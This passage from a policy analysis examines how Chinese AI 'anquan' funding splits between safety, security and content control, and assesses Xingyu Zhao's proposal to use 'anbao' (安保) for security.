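| Defending self-driving systems | Target | Outside attacker | The car and the people around it | Kinds of attack recognised, and accuracy | Protection of AI systems | 14.3 |
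| Auditing video platforms' recommendation algorithms | Source | Nobody | "Mainstream values" | Whether recommendations draw viewers away from those values | Content control | 16.4 |
| Inherent anquan and controllability of models | Source or target, depending on the project | Depends on the project | The model's owner in one part, unclear in another | Depends on the project | Cannot tell | 2.9 |

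The alignment and self-driving topics are fairly easy to classify as safety or security. The self-driving task's stated aim is broader than its targets, so its classification depends on the measured result.

The audit of recommendation algorithms is the hardest task to classify, but it is content control because it protects the Party's influence over public opinion. The harm it looks for is a drift away from values that the Party approves, and the broadcasting regulator will try out the results. The direction test would class it as safety work, because the system affects people outside it and nobody is attacking the system. A Western audit of the same platforms for videos promoting self-harm would be counted as safety without much argument, and it might use the same method.

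ETO's definition would not settle this case either. It defines side effects by what a system's makers or users intend, and here the regulator objects to something the platform may be content with. The work's purpose is the better guide for a funding total, because a reader who asks how much China spends on AI safety wants to know what the money is for. Someone studying technical capacity could reasonably prefer the direction test, since a team that learns to audit an algorithm without seeing its code can use that skill elsewhere. The analyst should record both answers so that either reader can use the data.

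The topic on inherent anquan stays in "cannot tell" because its parts are very different and applicants could choose among them. A reader guessing from the title would put it under safety or security depending on whether they thought of controlling AI or of theft.

### Reporting a range

The four topics are worth about RMB 34.1 million together. If safety means accident prevention and alignment, only the alignment topic certainly belongs there, so the lower figure for safety is RMB 0.5 million. Adding everything in "cannot tell" gives an upper figure of RMB 3.4 million. An analyst should publish both figures, along with the share of the money in "cannot tell", about 9% here.

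The audit needs separate treatment because its classification depends on the choice of rule, which better documents would not settle. Counting it as safety under the direction test would raise the range to RMB 16.9–19.8 million. Final reports could show what the teams on inherent anquan actually did, but they would not change the audit's purpose or direction of harm. Combining both kinds of doubt into one range of RMB 0.5–19.8 million would hide that most of its width comes from whether the audit counts as safety.

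Two people should code the topics separately before anyone adds them up. When ETO had a second group of researchers mark 256 of its articles, the two sets of yes-or-no judgements agreed 75% of the time. With eight or nine classes, agreement will probably be lower. Raw agreement can also overstate the coders' reliability when most items fall into one class. In one test in *Whose Safety?*, two language models agreed on 85% of labels, but their Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

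If the coders still disagree after comparing notes, the topic should go into "cannot tell" and the table should show both proposed classes. Replacing the range with its midpoint would give a single figure that is easier to quote, but it requires assuming that half the unsettled money went to safety, and nothing in a call guide supports that. In the two NSFC calls, where almost a third of the anquan money is unsettled, that assumption would add RMB 1.5 million to a safety estimate of about RMB 2.4 million.

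## A proposal to give security its own Chinese word

In a paper dated 15 May 2026, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University proposes that technical writers keep anquan (安全) for safety and use anbao (安保) for security. Coders have to search a call guide for attackers, assets and targets to tell which meaning of anquan its author intended, and separate words would save some of that work. Zhao is writing for engineers and does not discuss funding, but adopting the proposal would directly affect what a search of Chinese grant records finds.

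### The argument for two words

Zhao starts from the standards that Chinese engineers already follow, which call for different evidence for safety and security. For functional safety, in cars or industrial machinery, the evidence includes failure rates and the share of faults detected. For car cybersecurity and industrial control networks, it includes blocked attack routes and the handling of known vulnerabilities. One kind of evidence cannot replace the other, since a brake controller that almost never fails may still accept unauthorized commands.

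The shared word hides this difference in titles, keywords and review forms. Zhao also points out that Chinese lacks a general term for security. 信息安全 means information security and 网络安全 means cybersecurity, but neither covers, for example, a fraudster who talks an employee into handing over a password, so writers use anquan for the whole field.

As Zhao says, Chinese researchers know that the two concepts differ, but they have to explain the difference each time. Zhao draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on classification, which holds that categories built into forms and databases affect what an organisation notices and records. Some English phrases lose most of their meaning in translation. "Security-informed safety", the practice of taking attacks into account in a safety argument, becomes 安全知悉的安全, roughly "anquan-informed anquan".

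Zhao's main example is the tampered update to a self-driving car. Before the car goes on the road, its makers present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. The attacker's update defeats that claim. If the review papers call this a 安全问题, an "anquan problem", reviewers may check only whether the hazard analysis was complete, without asking for a model of likely attackers, proof that the signature check works, or controls on the software supply chain.

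This is plausible, but Zhao's example is hypothetical. The paper cites no review in which the shared word led someone to miss a threat, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Why anbao

Zhao considers several other words. Anfang (安防) already sounds natural in phrases such as 网络安防, but Chinese speakers associate it with burglar alarms, cameras and door-entry systems, which makes it too narrow for cryptography or the protection of model weights. 保密性 means only confidentiality. 安全防护, "safety/security protection", conveys the idea but is too long to use in compounds.

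Anbao already means security in diplomacy, as in 安保条约 (security treaty). China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police use it in the name of their arrangement for protecting Chinese staff and projects. The word also forms compounds easily and is similar enough to anquan for readers to guess its meaning.

Zhu (2025), in *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of "Nuclear Failsafe"*, sets out tests for a new technical term. The term should be accurate, have one meaning, read easily and lead a reader back to the original word, and a term already in wide use deserves some deference. Anbao leads back to the original well, since a translator would almost always render it as "security". It does less well on having one meaning, because in everyday Chinese it is the word for guarding buildings and events. 人工智能安保 could therefore suggest AI used to guard a stadium, which is AI for anquan.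 Zhao rejects anfang because of much the same association.

The glossary is for trial use in papers, textbooks and project documents. Its main changes are as follows.

| English | Usual Chinese | Zhao's term |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 安全 | 安全 or 安全性 |
| Security | 安全 | 安保 or 安保性 |
| Cybersecurity | 网络安全 | 网络安保 |
| Data security | 数据安全 | 数据安保 |
| AI safety | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安全 |
| AI security | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安保 |
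| Safety case | 安全论证 | 安全论证 |
| Security case | 安全论证 | 安保论证 |

Under the proposal's two-track rule, authors would keep the official names of laws, standards and institutions but use the new terms in their own analysis. On first mention they might write 网络安全 and add that their paper calls the field 网络安保. They would also put the English word in brackets after 安全性 or 安保性, and avoid using anquan alone for security in titles, abstracts and keywords. Zhao also invites later authors to cite the proposal instead of repeating its argument, which would make adoption fairly easy to track.

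### Three objections

#### Usage is already fixed

Zhao says the strongest objection is that anquan is already established in laws, textbooks, degree subjects and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that new papers and courses can adopt the new term without waiting for anyone, and that it will fall out of use if it proves useless. Zhao adds that entrenchment makes the change more urgent, because the ambiguity of anquan is becoming embedded in review checklists and database fields.

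The first part of the reply is sound, and there is better evidence for it than Zhao gives. Chinese nuclear specialists already use both words. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agreed on, has a chapter called 核安全与安保. Its 核安全 (nuclear safety) section covers accidents, and its 核安保 (nuclear security) section covers theft of radioactive material and devices built to expose people to radiation. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, uses 核安保 in the Chinese title of a guide to detecting material that has escaped regulatory control. The Center for AI Policy's remark that Chinese uses one word for both concepts is therefore too sweeping.

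The nuclear field also shows that an established technical term may do little to change official language. *核安全知识百问*, a set of questions and answers from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague the 核安全峰会. Xi Jinping set out his 核安全观 there, and the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国原子能法* (2025), the Atomic Energy Law, still directs the industry to follow it. Zhu translates 核安全 into English as "nuclear safety and security". 核安全 can therefore still mean either safety or security, although 核安保 reliably means security.

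This weakens Zhao's point about urgency. Many of the forms and databases that matter most belong to ministries and funders, and the two-track rule leaves their official names unchanged. Official endorsement might not be enough either. China's national terminology committee approved 故障安全 for "failsafe" in 2003, but Zhu still doubts that the nuclear version of the term has become common usage.

#### Anbao does not sound like computing

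Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing, and that anbao's public connotations are useful because computer security now concerns cars, factories and infrastructure. The comparison is a little weak because those words named new things, while anbao would have to replace a word that computer scientists use every day.

Hong Kong usage offers a better reply. *有關維護資訊保安的工作*, a 2025 paper for the city's legislature, uses 資訊保安 for information security. The word 保安 has the same two characters as anbao in reverse order, and is also an ordinary word for a security guard. It evidently does not sound too strange for government work on computers. But officials also use 安全 (anquan) for security. The same paper uses 網絡安全 for cybersecurity, and reports that the city's 網絡安全 incident centre handled 15,722 資訊保安 incidents in a year. A 2024 presentation by 陳禮國, a government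 manager, has 網絡保安 in its title and 網絡安全 in the speaker's job title.

The separate word for security has not spread to AI in Hong Kong either. In the presentation *香港人工智能治理及發展策略*, acting digital policy commissioner 張宜偉 (2026) uses AI安全 in the heading of a list of new risks that includes prompt injection, poisoned models and algorithmic bias. Zhao would call the first two anbao and the third anquan.

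#### Safety and security are intertwined

Zhao draws a comparison with medicine, where causes, symptoms and treatments affect one another but doctors still need a word for each. Research on methods that combine safety and security work supports this. Zhao describes a framework by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly that keeps the two kinds of work relatively independent and has the two teams exchange information at set points. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* also starts from a case that needs both words, in which attackers get past a language model's safety training.

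This is the most convincing of the three replies, at least for engineers. It helps a funding analyst less, because a project may study both safety and security. Zhao's rule for such work is to write 安全性与安保性, "safety and security", but an analyst can't tell from that label how to divide the money.

### Other ways of marking the difference

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Zhao's paper, but other Chinese authors have dealt with the problem differently, at least in English. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, write "security and safety" and shorten it to "SS". They work at Central South University, in two centres with "Safety & Security" in their English names. The double form reflects the breadth of anquan, but for counting it has the same drawback as Ding's slash.

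*AI Security*, a chapter in a Springer book that Harbin Institute of Technology lists among its research, uses the modifier "intrinsic" instead. It follows a chapter on using AI for cyberspace security, and defines "AI intrinsic security" as the vulnerabilities of AI systems themselves, from their data to their operation. The modifier separates work on AI from work that uses AI as a tool, which anbao cannot do. That distinction affects the totals more than the one between safety and security, because most of the AI anquan money in the four programmes was for projects that use AI only as a tool.

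Compounds can need marking too. Zhao maps 网络安全 to cybersecurity alone, but a translator asks on the blog joeythetranslator whether it might also mean "cyber safety", which covers harm to individuals such as online harassment. The social governance programme's task on online insults and defamation concerns this kind of harm, so renaming everything under 网络安全 as anbao would misclassify it as security.

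### What a grant counter would gain

If every funder and researcher adopted Zhao's terms, the roughly RMB 50 million for making AI itself safe or secure would be split, with about RMB 17 million for protecting AI systems counted as anbao. That would leave RMB 12.3 million for accident prevention and alignment, RMB 17.4 million for content control and RMB 3 million whose category is unclear from the call guides. The usefulness of the new word would then depend largely on which term covers content control.

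Zhao's glossary has no entry for content control, and the rest of the paper gives grounds for classing it as either safety or security. A chatbot that produces subversive text affects the world outside it, which makes this a safety problem under the direction test that Zhao adopts. But in answering the objection about the sound of anbao, Zhao says security protects "social order", among other things, and an official could easily put a political filter under that heading. If content control stays under anquan, accident prevention and alignment make up about 41% of the settled money under that word, compared with 25% of all the money before the change. If it moves to anbao, the anquan figure is much less mixed, but a count of AI security now includes censorship.

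Misuse causes a similar difficulty, because Zhao's account of safety includes harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", while the glossary defines AI security as resistance to misuse and other threats.

Having two words does not settle such cases in English. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* was written partly because people use the two terms interchangeably. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), a broad definition of safety could include dangerous content such as instructions for building weapons, while a narrower one might leave out bias.

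Official names are a larger obstacle. Zhao's rule covers laws, standards and institutions, and a funding programme's name is the same sort of official title. The cyberspace programme would keep its name, 网络空间安全治理, so a search of headings for anquan would still count the whole programme. Applicants to the two NSFC calls had to copy the official name of their research direction onto the form, so anquan would remain there too. The Chinese name of Zhao's own school, 国家网络安全学院, also contains the word and would not change.

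Partial adoption could even mislead analysts. Imagine 100 grants with 人工智能安全 in their titles, 40 for safety and 60 for security. If half the security titles switch to anbao, 70 titles still contain anquan. An analyst who knew of Zhao's proposal and counted all 70 as safety would be wrong about 30 of them, or 43%. One who had not heard of it would report that AI anquan research had fallen by 30%. Even if nine in ten security titles switched, 6 of the 46 titles still containing anquan would be for security. Security researchers would also bear more of the burden, because they would have to give up the word in the name of their field while safety researchers could go on writing as they do now.

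The gain is more likely to come from researchers' own writing. Teams in the data science call still have to write final reports and abstracts for NSFC's database. A team funded under the topic on inherent anquan could write 安保性 (security) for watermarking, or 安全性 (safety) for a study of neurons that makes a model less likely to fail. That would help classify most of the RMB 3 million that the two guides don't clearly assign to safety or security. The English word in brackets would be enough for this, even if anbao never caught on.
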